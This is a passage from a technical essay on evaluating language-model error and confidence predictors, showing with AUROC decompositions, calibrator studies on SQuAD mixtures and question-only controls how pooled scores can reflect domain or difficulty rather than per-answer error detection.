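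On a test set with eight answers per problem, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84 that the study set out to reconstruct. Bulut then tested the same probe within problems, using all 256 answers to each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It remained indistinguishable from chance at nine later points, up to 512 tokens into the answer. The two AUROCs come from different sets of answers, so they aren't exact terms of one decomposition, but the 22 problems contain 84% of all same-problem pairs in the collection.

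The pooled figure also fell, to 0.586 after 16 tokens. One would expect it to rise if the probe were following the progress of the solution. According to Bulut, the first activations still carry information about the problem statement, including the problem's difficulty, and this information fades as the answer gets longer.

Bulut estimated how high a score based on difficulty could go, using a proxy calculated without the answer being scored. The proxy is the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. On 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, it reached an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Published probes of internal activations had achieved a similar range, 0.79 to 0.95. On the same test answers as the four-token probe, with 255 other attempts available, the proxy reached 0.981. Difficulty alone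 could therefore have produced a score well above the probe's 0.849.

The proxy estimates a problem's base rate from the model's other attempts, leaving out the answer under test, so it scores every wrong attempt higher than every correct one on the same problem. If the model gets six of ten attempts right, five of the other nine are right for a correct attempt, and six of the other nine are right for a wrong one. The within-problem AUROC is therefore exactly zero. This zero is an artifact of leaving out the answer, and the right reference for a score without information about the individual answer is still 0.5.

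In a follow-up analysis, Bulut trained a separate probe on each of the 22 problems. Although the average was at chance, three problems showed a strong signal, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. These problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had skipped the reasoning and gone straight to an answer. Some errors can therefore be detected from the start, but they are rare and contributed almost nothing to the published-style result. Bulut also subtracted each problem's average activation before training, which removes most of what identifies the problem. The resulting probe was at chance after four tokens and reached an AUROC of 0.556 after 32.

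Most test sets contain only one answer per question, so answers to the same question cannot be compared. λ is then zero, and pooled AUROC consists entirely of comparisons between different questions. An assessor can still check whether a predictor improves on one that sees only the question, which is the third test. Bulut ran a version of this check with two small models, under an analysis plan fixed in advance. The problem's difficulty rating, topic and simple text statistics predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of the answer raised it to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17. With only 33 test runs, the experiment could not rule out a moderate improvement.

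Zhou and colleagues found more mixed results for scores that need no training. They gave five models the questions from three mathematics and science benchmarks and collected 512 answers per question. One of their scores, the logit gap, measures how far the model's top choice for the next token is ahead of its twentieth, averaged over the whole answer. Its AUROC was 0.801 on pairs of answers to different questions and 0.583 on pairs of answers to the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as the first figure, because 99% of all pairs involved different questions.

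The average for same-question pairs again varies widely, from 0.498 for one of the Gemma models to 0.642 for Qwen3-32B. It also depends on which part of the answer the score covers. The opening tokens were close to chance at separating answers to the same question, which agrees with Bulut's result. The tokens that state the final answer did better, at 0.633 on a slightly different average that weights questions equally. Evidence about the individual answer seems to appear mostly near the end, so a probe that reads only the start would probably miss most of it.

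A difficulty signal is still useful for abstention, because a system that shows one answer per question has to decide which questions to answer. The same signal would not help a system choose the best of ten answers to one question. For abstention, the most relevant comparison is therefore usually between different questions in the same domain. Comparing answers to the same question is a stricter and narrower test of whether the predictor has any evidence that a particular answer is wrong.

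### What a good within-domain score can still hide

Within-domain AUROC controls only for the domains the assessor defined. In the MMLU example from the first test, a predictor that recognizes only whether a question is about algebra or anatomy has a within-domain AUROC of 0.67 if the assessor treats MMLU as a single domain, but 0.50 if the assessor splits it by subject. This is the original confound on a finer scale, and the same decomposition applies, with the dataset in place of the whole test set and subjects in place of domains.

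Difficulty can have the same effect without any recognizable topic. Long questions, rare names or an unusual format may all make errors more likely, and a predictor that reacts to them will have a within-domain AUROC above 0.5. This score doesn't show why these features correlate with errors, which determines whether relying on them is a fault. If rare names cause trouble for the base model everywhere, the predictor has learned something that will remain useful on new data, but if they happen to mark the harder half of one dataset, it has learned another shortcut.

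Answers to a single question, or attempts at a single task, can still differ in an irrelevant way that predicts the outcome. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a language model that acts in text-based environments to state at every step how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed. Failed attempts tend to run longer. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, about 20% of early steps belonged to attempts that succeeded, compared with under 6% of all steps. The step number therefore predicts failure without any information about what the model did. On recorded attempts in three environments, step number and output length alone had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86, and did better than the trained confidence score in two of the three.

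Matching on the nuisance variable as well solves this problem. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and step number, and analyzed the first three steps separately. In ALFWorld, training raised the pooled AUROC for those early steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. The within-task AUROC did not detectably improve, so the agent had mainly become better at ranking tasks. In TextWorld, a second environment, the within-task AUROC for early steps rose by 0.07 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13).

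Each additional matching condition leaves fewer pairs to compare. In ALFWorld, the within-task changes were measured on only 7 to 13 tasks, because only those had both a success and a failure before and after training. The intervals are therefore wide, and a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. An assessor should start with the domain labels, add the one or two finer divisions most likely to matter (subject, question format, answer length), and stop when the groups become too small to measure.

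### Computing and reporting scores by domain

The first step is to count the correct and wrong answers in each domain, since the smaller count largely determines how precisely one can measure AUROC. If a score carries no information and has no ties, the standard error of its AUROC is √[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)], where m is the number of correct answers and n the number of wrong ones. The table gives the range in which the AUROC of such a score would fall 95% of the time.

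| Rarer outcome | Commoner outcome | Range for an uninformative score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 27 | 123 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 50 | 450 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the effect the assessor wants to detect, so there is no universal minimum. Within-domain AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.65 are common in the studies above, and these will often be indistinguishable from chance if the rarer class, correct or wrong, has fewer than about 50 answers. When errors are scarce, collecting more correct answers hardly helps. Even with unlimited correct answers, the range around chance with 50 wrong ones is 0.42 to 0.58.

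The second row has the same counts as data-to-text in the RAGTruth test set. ReDeEP scores 0.395 on that task, which is below chance but within the range that luck could produce. Its 0.577 on summaries could also be luck. Only its 0.636 on question answering is clearly different from chance, and its average of 0.55 over the three tasks is about 1.8 standard errors above chance. There is strong evidence that most of ReDeEP's pooled score comes from differences between tasks, but only weak evidence either way on whether it detects errors within a task.

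The usual way to compute the intervals is the bootstrap, which recalculates the AUROC on many random resamples of the data. If the test set contains several answers to each question, the resampling must draw questions with all their answers, as Bulut and Zhou and colleagues do. Drawing answers one by one treats them as independent and makes the intervals too narrow. Questions that share a passage, as many do in SQuAD, must also be drawn together. Among twenty domains, about one will fall outside its 95% range by chance, even if the predictor cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

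Some domains will have very few errors. In the commonsense set from the first test, which had five errors in 200 answers, an AUROC of 0.70 would mean almost nothing. AUROC is undefined for a domain in which every answer is right. The assessor should list such domains with their counts and either collect more errors or give no AUROC, because leaving them out of the report would hide that nobody has tested the predictor there.

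Combining the domains into one number requires choosing weights. Weighting each domain by its number of pairs matches the decomposition, but large domains then dominate because the number of pairs grows with the square of a domain's size. At the same accuracy, a dataset of 1,000 questions has 100 times as many pairs as one of 100 questions. Equal weighting avoids this but gives small, noisy domains as much influence as large ones.

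The choice of weights can change the conclusion. For Gemma 4-26B, Zhou and colleagues report a same-question AUROC of 0.568 when each question has equal weight, which suggests a weak signal, but 0.498 when each pair does, which suggests none. Bulut weights each problem by its number of failures and also reports the pair-weighted average. Reporting two averages takes one extra line and shows readers whether the result depends on the weights.

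Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, argue that the equally weighted average should be the main summary when test sets differ in difficulty. Their benchmark has four parts with different combinations of text, images and sound, and accuracy ranges from about 40% to over 80%. On answers from a Gemini model, Semantic Volume, a score that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, had the best pooled AUROC at 0.637. One of their own scores, which measures how closely the model's reasoning matches the images and sound, had 0.612. When AUROC was averaged over the four parts instead, their score led by 0.610 to 0.602. That difference is too small to establish which method is better, but the pooled lead of 0.025 clearly overstated the case for Semantic Volume.

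An average across domains can also hide a domain where higher scores go with lower accuracy. In the audio part of the same benchmark, Ghinassi and colleagues found that agreement among the Gemini model's repeated answers was associated with lower accuracy. The same measure worked as expected on another model's answers. An operator with many audio questions would need the separate figures for each domain to see this problem.

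To compare two predictors, the assessor should calculate their difference in AUROC within each domain, using the same questions for both. The predictors tend to make mistakes on the same items, so the difference can be clear even when their separate intervals overlap. A useful report gives, for each domain, the numbers of correct and wrong answers, the AUROC with its interval, and the difference from MaxProb or another simple score. It also gives λ, the within-domain and between-domain averages, and the between-domain figure that the domain label alone would achieve.

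AUROC summarizes the ranking over all thresholds, but an operator uses only one. Risk-coverage curves for each domain show the error rate at each threshold. Within a domain, a domain-only score orders the answers at random, so its expected error rate is the same at every coverage. In the SQuAD example, the curves would be flat at 19% for SQuAD and 61% for the other dataset. If a predictor detects errors, its curve must fall below the flat line as coverage decreases, and the distance below the line shows how much abstaining reduces the error rate.

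The left end of these curves needs careful interpretation because it is based on few answers. At 10% coverage, a domain with 150 answers contributes only 15, so one more error raises the error rate by almost seven points. Confidence scores can also fail to rank the most confident cases correctly. Hathidara found that within the most confident 10% of steps, higher confidence did not reliably mean a higher success rate, although the group as a whole did much better than average.

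Each domain's curve should also mark where the system's actual threshold falls. In the SQuAD example, the domain-only score reaches 51% coverage at 80% accuracy by answering 100% of the SQuAD questions and 2% of those in the other dataset. Users with questions like those in the other dataset would almost never get an answer, and 61% of the answers they did get would be wrong.

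## What the original SQuAD experiment shows

Later papers on trained calibrators still use Kamath and colleagues' seven features as a baseline. Their 2020 paper gives enough detail to apply both tests, because it reports the base model's accuracy on each dataset and, in an appendix, how the answered questions split between SQuAD and the other datasets.

### Design and results

Kamath and colleagues trained the calibrator, a random forest, on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on and 1,600 questions from the known out-of-domain dataset. They tuned it on 400 more questions from each source. The five datasets other than SQuAD give 20 pairings of a known and an unknown dataset, and the results are averages over all 20. They also trained a control version of the calibrator on 3,200 SQuAD questions only.

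| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Risk-coverage area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain label (calculated in the first test) | 51.2% | 0% | 25.5 |
| MaxProb | 48.23% | 21.07% | 20.54 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.67% | 26.68% | 19.27 |
| Calibrator trained on the mixture | 56.06% | 29.42% | 18.47 |
| Best possible | 74.92% | 66.59% | 9.64 |

The calibrator passes the first test, since its area is seven points better than the domain label's. But MaxProb, which needs no training, beats the label by five points. Most of the calibrator's error detection could therefore come from the base model's probabilities, which are among its inputs. Training the calibrator added 7.8 points of coverage at 80% accuracy, 8.4 points at 90%, and 2.1 points of area over MaxProb.

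### Where the extra answers come from

The appendix gives the share of answered questions that came from SQuAD, and the accuracy on those questions and on the rest. Multiplying each domain's share by total coverage gives the fraction of that domain that the system answered.

| Target and score | SQuAD questions answered | Accuracy on them | Other questions answered | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
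| 80%, MaxProb | 59% | 92.5% | 37% | 58.0% |
| 80%, calibrator | 76% | 89.1% | 36% | 59.6% |
| 90%, MaxProb | 29% | 97.4% | 14% | 71.2% |
| 90%, calibrator | 46% | 94.4% | 13% | 72.3% |

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator answers about 650 more SQuAD questions than MaxProb and about 30 fewer from the other dataset, so the whole gain in coverage comes from SQuAD questions.

The fractions are approximate because they are products of averages over 20 pairings. Combining them with the accuracies in the table gives an overall accuracy of 79.2% for MaxProb and 79.5% for the calibrator. Both should be 80%, so the error is probably small.

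The calibrator doesn't seem to rank the SQuAD questions much better than MaxProb does. MaxProb's accuracy is 97.4% at 29% coverage and 92.5% at 59%, while the calibrator's is 94.4% at 46% and 89.1% at 76%. All four points lie on one smooth curve. If MaxProb's less confident answers are also less accurate, its two points imply an accuracy of at least 93.8% at 46% coverage, so the calibrator's advantage there is at most 0.6 points.

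On the other datasets, the calibrator gets about 866 of 1,454 answers right, and MaxProb gets about 860 of 1,482. At equal coverage, the calibrator would be a little over one point more accurate, which is a real but small improvement in error detection.

The calibrator therefore mostly learned to accept SQuAD answers at a lower MaxProb than other answers. MaxProb needed this correction because, at the same MaxProb, an answer was much more likely to be correct on SQuAD than elsewhere. In the log-odds identity, training mainly supplied the base-rate term.

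The calibrator as a whole still detects errors. If it recognized only the domain, the answers it gave on the other datasets would be right 38.9% of the time, which is BERT's average there. Its answers are actually right 59.6% of the time. Favoring the easier datasets cannot explain the higher accuracy, because BERT's accuracy is only 48.4% even on TriviaQA, the easiest of the five. But MaxProb alone reaches 58.0%, so nearly all of this ability was there before anyone trained a calibrator.

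### Test sets with only one domain

Kamath and colleagues also varied the proportion of SQuAD questions, from none to all, in both the calibrator's training data and the test set. The calibrator's advantage in area was largest for mixtures and close to zero with no SQuAD questions or only SQuAD questions. Those two cases are versions of the second test, because the test set contains only one dataset. The result agrees with the split above.

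At each end, however, the calibrator had also trained on a single domain, so the experiment doesn't show how the mixture-trained calibrator would rank answers within SQuAD. Kamath and colleagues published their code and data, so an assessor could rerun the experiment and compute the within-domain AUROC directly.

Another of their experiments tests errors that a domain-based score is unlikely to find. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that look much like ordinary SQuAD questions but that the passage doesn't answer. A base model trained on the original SQuAD gets all of these added questions wrong. When the researchers used low confidence to classify questions as unanswerable, the calibrator scored 54.0% and MaxProb 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always choosing the more common class. Neither method detects these errors well, and training the calibrator hardly helped.

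### What the seven features contribute

To see which features mattered, Kamath and colleagues removed them and retrained the calibrator.

| Features removed | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Risk-coverage area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.06% | 29.42% | 18.47 |
| Answer length | 55.67% | 29.30% | 18.60 |
| Highest probability | 55.46% | 29.27% | 18.61 |
| Second to fifth probabilities | 54.29% | 26.67% | 19.11 |
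| Passage length | 51.73% | 24.24% | 19.79 |
| All five probabilities | 24.57% | 0.08% | 26.41 |

Removing all the probabilities hurts performance by far the most. This looks like strong evidence against pure domain recognition, since only the probabilities directly reflect how sure the base model was. But the drop in coverage overstates the effect, because the 80% accuracy target is so close to BERT's accuracy on SQuAD.

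Measured by area, however, the calibrator does almost as well with only passage length and answer length left (26.41) as a perfect domain label does (25.5), even though the two lengths reveal nothing about the base model's confidence. The calibrator may use them partly in other ways, such as to detect suspiciously long answers, but they clearly carry enough information to support a domain-based strategy.

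Removing one feature at a time can also understate a feature's importance when other features carry similar information. Dropping the highest probability lowers coverage by only 0.6 points, presumably because the forest can use the other four probabilities. Passage length has no such substitute, and removing it lowers coverage by 4.3 points, more than half of the calibrator's gain over MaxProb.

Whether added features help can also depend on the measure. Kamath's master's thesis, *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering* (2020), reports that adding question length and the overlap between passage and question raised coverage at 90% accuracy but did not improve the area under the curve.

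### Why passage length is ambiguous

Kamath and colleagues give two reasons why passage length could be useful. A longer passage contains more candidate answers, which makes the question harder, so length would help detect errors. Length also helps identify the dataset, so it would help recognize the domain.

Both are plausible. If any stretch of text can be an answer, a passage of average SQuAD length (137 tokens) has about 9,500 candidates, while one of average NewsQA length (599 tokens) has about 180,000. At the same time, *Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (2022) found that some datasets in this collection contain mainly short passages, some mainly long ones, and some a combination. Part of the difference comes from how Fisch and colleagues prepared the data for the shared task. They joined multiple paragraphs or documents into one passage and cut it off after 800 tokens. In a dataset with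 many long documents, many passages would therefore be close to 800 tokens long, which is an easy pattern for a random forest to detect.

The published results can't distinguish between the two explanations, but an experiment could do so by shuffling the passage lengths among questions from the same dataset, then retraining and retesting the calibrator. Shuffling preserves each dataset's typical lengths but removes any link between a passage's length and the difficulty of its question. If the calibrator did as well as before, that would mean it uses length to recognize the domain, whereas a loss of the full 4.3 points would mean it uses length to judge individual questions.

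### What training on SQuAD alone can teach

The calibrator trained only on SQuAD achieves 5.4 of the 7.8 points gained at 80% accuracy and about 60% of the gain in area. It can't have memorized that other datasets have lower accuracy, because its training data included none of them. This result is the experiment's best evidence against the memorization form of domain recognition.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the unfamiliarity form. When all the test questions in the proportion experiment came from SQuAD, a calibrator trained on SQuAD was hardly better than MaxProb. Its gain on mixtures must therefore come from ranking answers better within the unfamiliar dataset or from giving that dataset lower scores as a group. A rule learned only from SQuAD can lower the scores of the whole group. If long SQuAD passages are slightly harder, for example, a random forest will give them lower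 scores, and it will treat any longer passage like the longest in its training data. Most NewsQA questions would then receive low scores.

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) provide a partial check in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. They trained a similar calibrator on held-out SQuAD questions and tested it on each dataset separately. Its area was 6.15 on SQuAD, against 6.71 for MaxProb, and averaged 45.93 on the five other datasets, against 46.73. Training only on SQuAD therefore slightly improves the ranking within unfamiliar datasets. The gain on mixtures in the original experiment was larger, at 1.27 points. Areas for separate datasets don't simply add up to the area for a mixture, but the comparison suggests that part of that gain comes from better ranking between domains.

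Varshney and colleagues concluded that no method they tested consistently and considerably outperformed MaxProb. This doesn't contradict the original result, because they didn't test the mixtures on which the calibrator had done better.

They also found a large gain that did not come from telling datasets apart. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral. On one such dataset, the base model was right for 94% of its "entailment" verdicts, 91% of its "contradiction" verdicts and 76% of its "neutral" ones. A calibrator that received the verdict as a feature cut the area from 7.36 to 3.88, which the researchers attribute to these differences. The calibrator had learned how often each kind of verdict was right on that dataset. On other datasets, where those rates may not hold, the area fell only from 53.59 to 52.35.

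Better confidence features reduce the benefit of seeing other domains in training. Kamath and colleagues used test-time dropout, running BERT 30 times on each question with different parts of the network randomly switched off. Averaging the resulting probabilities gave a coverage of 57.5% at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the trained calibrator. Adding features from these runs to the calibrator raised coverage to 58.4% with SQuAD-only training and 60.0% with the mixture. The benefit of out-of-domain training fell from 2.4 points to 1.6.

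### Which datasets help each other

The calibrator beat MaxProb for every pairing of known and unknown datasets, but by different amounts. Training on TriviaQA helped most with SearchQA and vice versa, and both take their passages from web snippets. NewsQA, the only other dataset not based on Wikipedia, helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA.

This pattern fits a calibrator that recognizes passages unlike SQuAD's. BERT is much more accurate on TriviaQA than on SearchQA, so a calibrator that memorized BERT's accuracy on one would be far off on the other. But it only needs to score both below SQuAD, which is easy because their passages resemble each other. HotpotQA has short Wikipedia passages, so passage length is less useful for telling it apart from SQuAD. *No Mean Feat* (2025) reports averages of 247 tokens for HotpotQA and 162 for SQuAD in its own versions of the data.

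Kamath and colleagues explain the HotpotQA result differently. They point to its multi-step questions, on which the base model may fail for reasons that an abstention model doesn't learn from the other datasets. The transfer results are compatible with both this explanation, which is about errors, and the previous one, which is about domains.

Training the calibrator on the unknown dataset itself helped only moderately, lowering the area from 18.47 to 17.87. It should have helped a lot if the calibrator mainly needed to learn what that dataset looks like. Using the same data to retrain BERT and relying on MaxProb worked better, with an area of 16.35.

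The researchers also read samples of the calibrator's most extreme mistakes. With NewsQA used for training and TriviaQA for testing, 62% of the sampled confident answers marked wrong were valid alternatives or slightly different stretches of text. For HotpotQA, the figure was 34%. Exact-match labels wrongly counted these answers as errors, so the calibrator is probably somewhat better than its score suggests. Some of the accuracy gap between datasets may also reflect how strictly answers must match the references. If so, a predictor that learns the gap is partly learning how answers are marked.

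Of the sampled TriviaQA questions on which the system wrongly abstained, 45% required linking expressions far apart in the passage, and 25% had passages without enough evidence for the answer. In 16%, the text used phrases uncommon in SQuAD and NewsQA, such as "said bye bye" for "banned". The calibrator does not take words as input, so unusual wording could affect it only through BERT's probabilities. In HotpotQA, 65% of the sampled wrong abstentions had only one plausible answer in the passage, so BERT may have guessed correctly without following the reasoning. Low confidence in such a guess is reasonable, even though the evaluation counts the abstention as a mistake.

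### Repeating the test with a stronger model

In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) tested the same seven features with RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. They measured F1 on answered questions, averaged over all coverage levels, so higher is better here. When testing on one dataset, they trained the calibrator on 500 questions from the same dataset. When testing on a mixture, they trained it on SQuAD and a second dataset that was not in the test.

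| Test data | MaxProb | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA alone | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| SQuAD and TriviaQA | 88.7 | 91.4 |
| HotpotQA alone | 75.7 | 76.8 |
| SQuAD and HotpotQA | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Adversarial SQuAD alone | 70.9 | 76.8 |
| SQuAD and adversarial SQuAD | 85.0 | 85.6 to 86.1 |

(The mixture rows use HotpotQA as the known dataset for TriviaQA, TriviaQA for HotpotQA, and either one for adversarial SQuAD.)

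The original pattern also appears with TriviaQA. The calibrator gained nothing on TriviaQA alone, even after training on it, but gained 2.7 points when the test also included SQuAD questions. With HotpotQA, the gain was 1.1 points with or without SQuAD, so the pattern doesn't hold there.

Adversarial SQuAD, which adds to SQuAD passages a sentence that resembles the question and contains a false answer, shows the reverse. Ye and Durrett note that the seven features can't distinguish these passages well from ordinary ones. A calibrator trained on other datasets therefore gained little on the mixture. Within adversarial SQuAD, however, training on 500 examples raised the score by almost six points. The seven features can therefore help detect errors when MaxProb is misleading and the training data contain the relevant kind of error.

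Ye and Durrett estimated how much each word in the question and passage had influenced the base model's answer, then added those estimates and information about parts of speech to the calibrator. Within single datasets, this improved on the seven features by 1.4 to 7.1 points, so the original calibrator's features did not capture all the available evidence of individual errors.

### Adding the question and passage to the features

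The seven features reveal little about a question's content. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, added an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the question and passage together. To get it, they averaged the last-layer activations of their base model, a BERT model trained on SQuAD. They trained their calibrator on SQuAD and one other dataset, then tested it on new questions from both and on four datasets not used in its training.

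The table gives their AUROC values. The first row is calculated from the accuracies Kamath and colleagues reported, assuming the pool had equal numbers of examples from each of the four unseen datasets.

| Features | SQuAD and HotpotQA | Four unseen datasets | SQuAD and Natural Questions | Four unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset label only | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| MaxProb | 0.580 | 0.565 | 0.715 | 0.667 |
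| Original features with dropout | 0.623 | 0.607 | 0.755 | 0.692 |
| Embedding from the base model | 0.668 | 0.641 | 0.763 | 0.694 |
| Embedding and original features | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.770 | 0.704 |

The embedding improves every result, but on SQuAD and HotpotQA even the combined features do no better than a dataset label would. Adding an embedding of a paraphrased passage raised the AUROC to 0.703. On Natural Questions, the calibrator clearly beats the label, but so does MaxProb. The label's figures are only a rough guide because the two teams used different data. The original experiment used only hard HotpotQA questions, so the label would probably score a few points lower on the other team's easier selection.

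Zhang and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of SQuAD and HotpotQA questions. A straight line almost separated the two datasets, while correct and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart. The embedding therefore makes the domain easy to recognize, and a calibrator trained on both datasets is likely to use that information.

The embedding also contains information about errors within a dataset. On adversarial SQuAD, a calibrator trained on similar examples had an AUROC of 0.537 with the original features and 0.632 with the embedding. When it was trained on six ordinary datasets instead, the AUROCs were 0.522 and 0.536, so most of the improvement didn't transfer. On Natural Questions, the base model was T5, which wrote its answers after seeing only the question. Adding the question embedding to T5's own probability raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.929. All these questions come from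 one dataset, so the gain can't come from recognizing datasets, though it may come from recognizing types of question that T5 usually gets wrong.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the base model's embedding with one from an ordinary BERT model not trained on question answering. This calibrator received the question and passage but no information about the base model's answer or confidence. Its AUROC was 0.652 on SQuAD and HotpotQA, higher than with the original features, and 0.740 on SQuAD and Natural Questions, slightly lower than with the original features.

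Varshney and colleagues got a much worse result with a calibrator that read the input text but trained on SQuAD alone. Its area was 14.72 on SQuAD, more than twice MaxProb's, and 60.31 on the other datasets. With the accuracies from the original experiment, a random score would have an area of about 19 on SQuAD and 61 on the others, so this calibrator learned a little about SQuAD and almost nothing that carried over. The two text-based calibrators differ in design as well as training data, but only the successful one had two datasets with different base rates to learn from.

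## Third test: what can be predicted without seeing the model?

Zhang and colleagues built a calibrator on an ordinary BERT embedding, and it predicted some of a base model's errors without access to the model's answer or confidence.

The third test uses a question-only predictor as a control. The assessor trains it on the same questions and right-or-wrong labels as the correctness predictor being tested, then compares the two on the same test set. Because the labels record the base model's past errors, the question-only predictor can learn, for example, that the model is poor at algebra. But it has no information about how the model handled a particular test question, so its score for that question would be the same whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

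This control covers more than the domain label of the first test because it can pick up subject, format, length and difficulty without the assessor having to name them. A high question-only score therefore doesn't prove domain recognition. It may also reflect differences in difficulty between questions in the same domain.

### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Seo and colleagues turned this control into a measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect. They applied it to probes that read an activation vector of LLaMA-3-8B at the first position of the answer. That vector reflects both the question and the model's own state, such as whether the model has the fact it needs. The method estimates the contribution of the question and subtracts it:

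1. Run LLaMA-3-8B on a set of questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Train a three-layer neural network to predict these marks from the activation vector, and measure its AUROC on new questions.
3. Pass the same questions through Sentence-BERT, a text encoder that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
4. Train a second network of the same design to predict LLaMA's marks from those numbers. Its AUROC is the Approximate Question-side Effect.
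5. Subtract the second AUROC from the first. The remainder is the estimate of what the probe gains from the model's own state.

Seo and colleagues deliberately chose a small encoder, Sentence-BERT, which has 22.7 million parameters. They assume that it is large enough to recognize a question's subject and format but too small to hold much factual knowledge.

They describe two main shortcuts that such an encoder could use. One is the domain. LLaMA's accuracy differs so much between ParaRel's subject areas partly because of how the dataset marks answers. ParaRel asks which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can therefore do well by learning that answers to "field of work" questions are often marked wrong. The other is the question type. In Mintaka, a set of trivia questions written by crowd workers, LLaMA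 gets 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those that ask for a number.

Seo and colleagues made stricter versions of their datasets to weaken these shortcuts. They trained on 15 ParaRel domains and tested on 16 others. They removed questions with a yes-or-no answer or a choice between two options from HotpotQA, which they used without its supporting passages. They removed yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka, then also separated its domains. They created the fourth dataset, Explain, which consists of requests to explain a named person, place or work.

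| Dataset and version | Question-only | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer question types | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
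| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

(The differences are recalculated from the listed scores. The paper prints 0.085 for the original Mintaka and 0.122 for the original HotpotQA. The HotpotQA figure uses a question-only score of 0.684, which the paper elsewhere gives for a different dataset.)

On the original ParaRel, a small text encoder that sees only the question, without access to LLaMA's activations, comes close to the probe's score. For a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the question-only predictor reaches an AUROC of 0.860 and the probe reaches 0.899. An AUROC near 0.9 on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects errors.

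The scores don't support the further conclusion that the probe uses the model's own state more when the shortcuts are weaker. Seo and colleagues base this conclusion on the last column, where the difference is larger in most of the stricter versions.

### Why subtracting AUROCs misleads

AUROC has a maximum of 1, so a cue adds less to a high score than to a low one. Suppose that a question-side cue and a model-side cue are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution, the best combination of the two cues satisfies:

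[Φ⁻¹(AUROC of both)]² = [Φ⁻¹(AUROC of question cue)]² + [Φ⁻¹(AUROC of model cue)]²

For example, a model-side cue with an AUROC of 0.70 on its own would reach 0.71 when combined with a question-side cue at 0.576, a gain of about 0.14 over the question-side cue alone. Combined with a question-side cue at 0.826, it would reach 0.86, a gain of 0.03. The values 0.576 and 0.826 are the two question-only scores for ParaRel, so the difference there would have risen sharply even if the model-side cue had stayed the same.

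The formula can also be reversed to estimate the strength of the model-side cue. On ParaRel, the cue's estimated AUROC falls from 0.78 in the original version to 0.69 with new domains, although subtraction shows its strength doubling. The estimate also falls from 0.73 to 0.70 on Mintaka (original to strictest version), from 0.75 to 0.73 on HotpotQA and from 0.81 to 0.65 on Explain. The assumptions are crude, since the cues are probably correlated and a trained network may not combine them perfectly. But the order of the results clearly depends on the scale, and there is no reason to prefer plain subtraction.

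The choice of measure matters in the same way. On HotpotQA without two-option questions, the probe leads by 0.178 in AUROC but by only 0.3 points in accuracy (76.3% compared with 76.0%).

On new domains, the question-only predictor does badly because what it learned about its training domains no longer applies. The new domains may still have very different base rates, so a question-only predictor trained on them might do as well as before. The difference between the probe and the question-only predictor on new domains therefore measures which one transfers better, not how much of the probe's original score came from the model's state.

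A better comparison uses log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the actual outcome. The assessor trains one predictor on the question embedding and another on the embedding and the activations together. The drop in log loss from the first to the second estimates how much information the activations add beyond the question. Unlike AUROC, information is additive, so the information from the question and the information the activations add to it sum to the total. An assessor who prefers AUROC can group test questions with similar question-only scores and compute the probe's AUROC within each group, as in the second test.

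The assessor should also compare confidence scores with the question-only predictor. Seo and colleagues do not apply their measure to these scores because they consider a single number too compressed to carry much information about the question. But a score based only on the domain is also a single number, and MaxProb already varied with the dataset on SQuAD mixtures.

### What an encoder can learn from a question

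The subtraction also depends on the encoder capturing neither too much nor too little.

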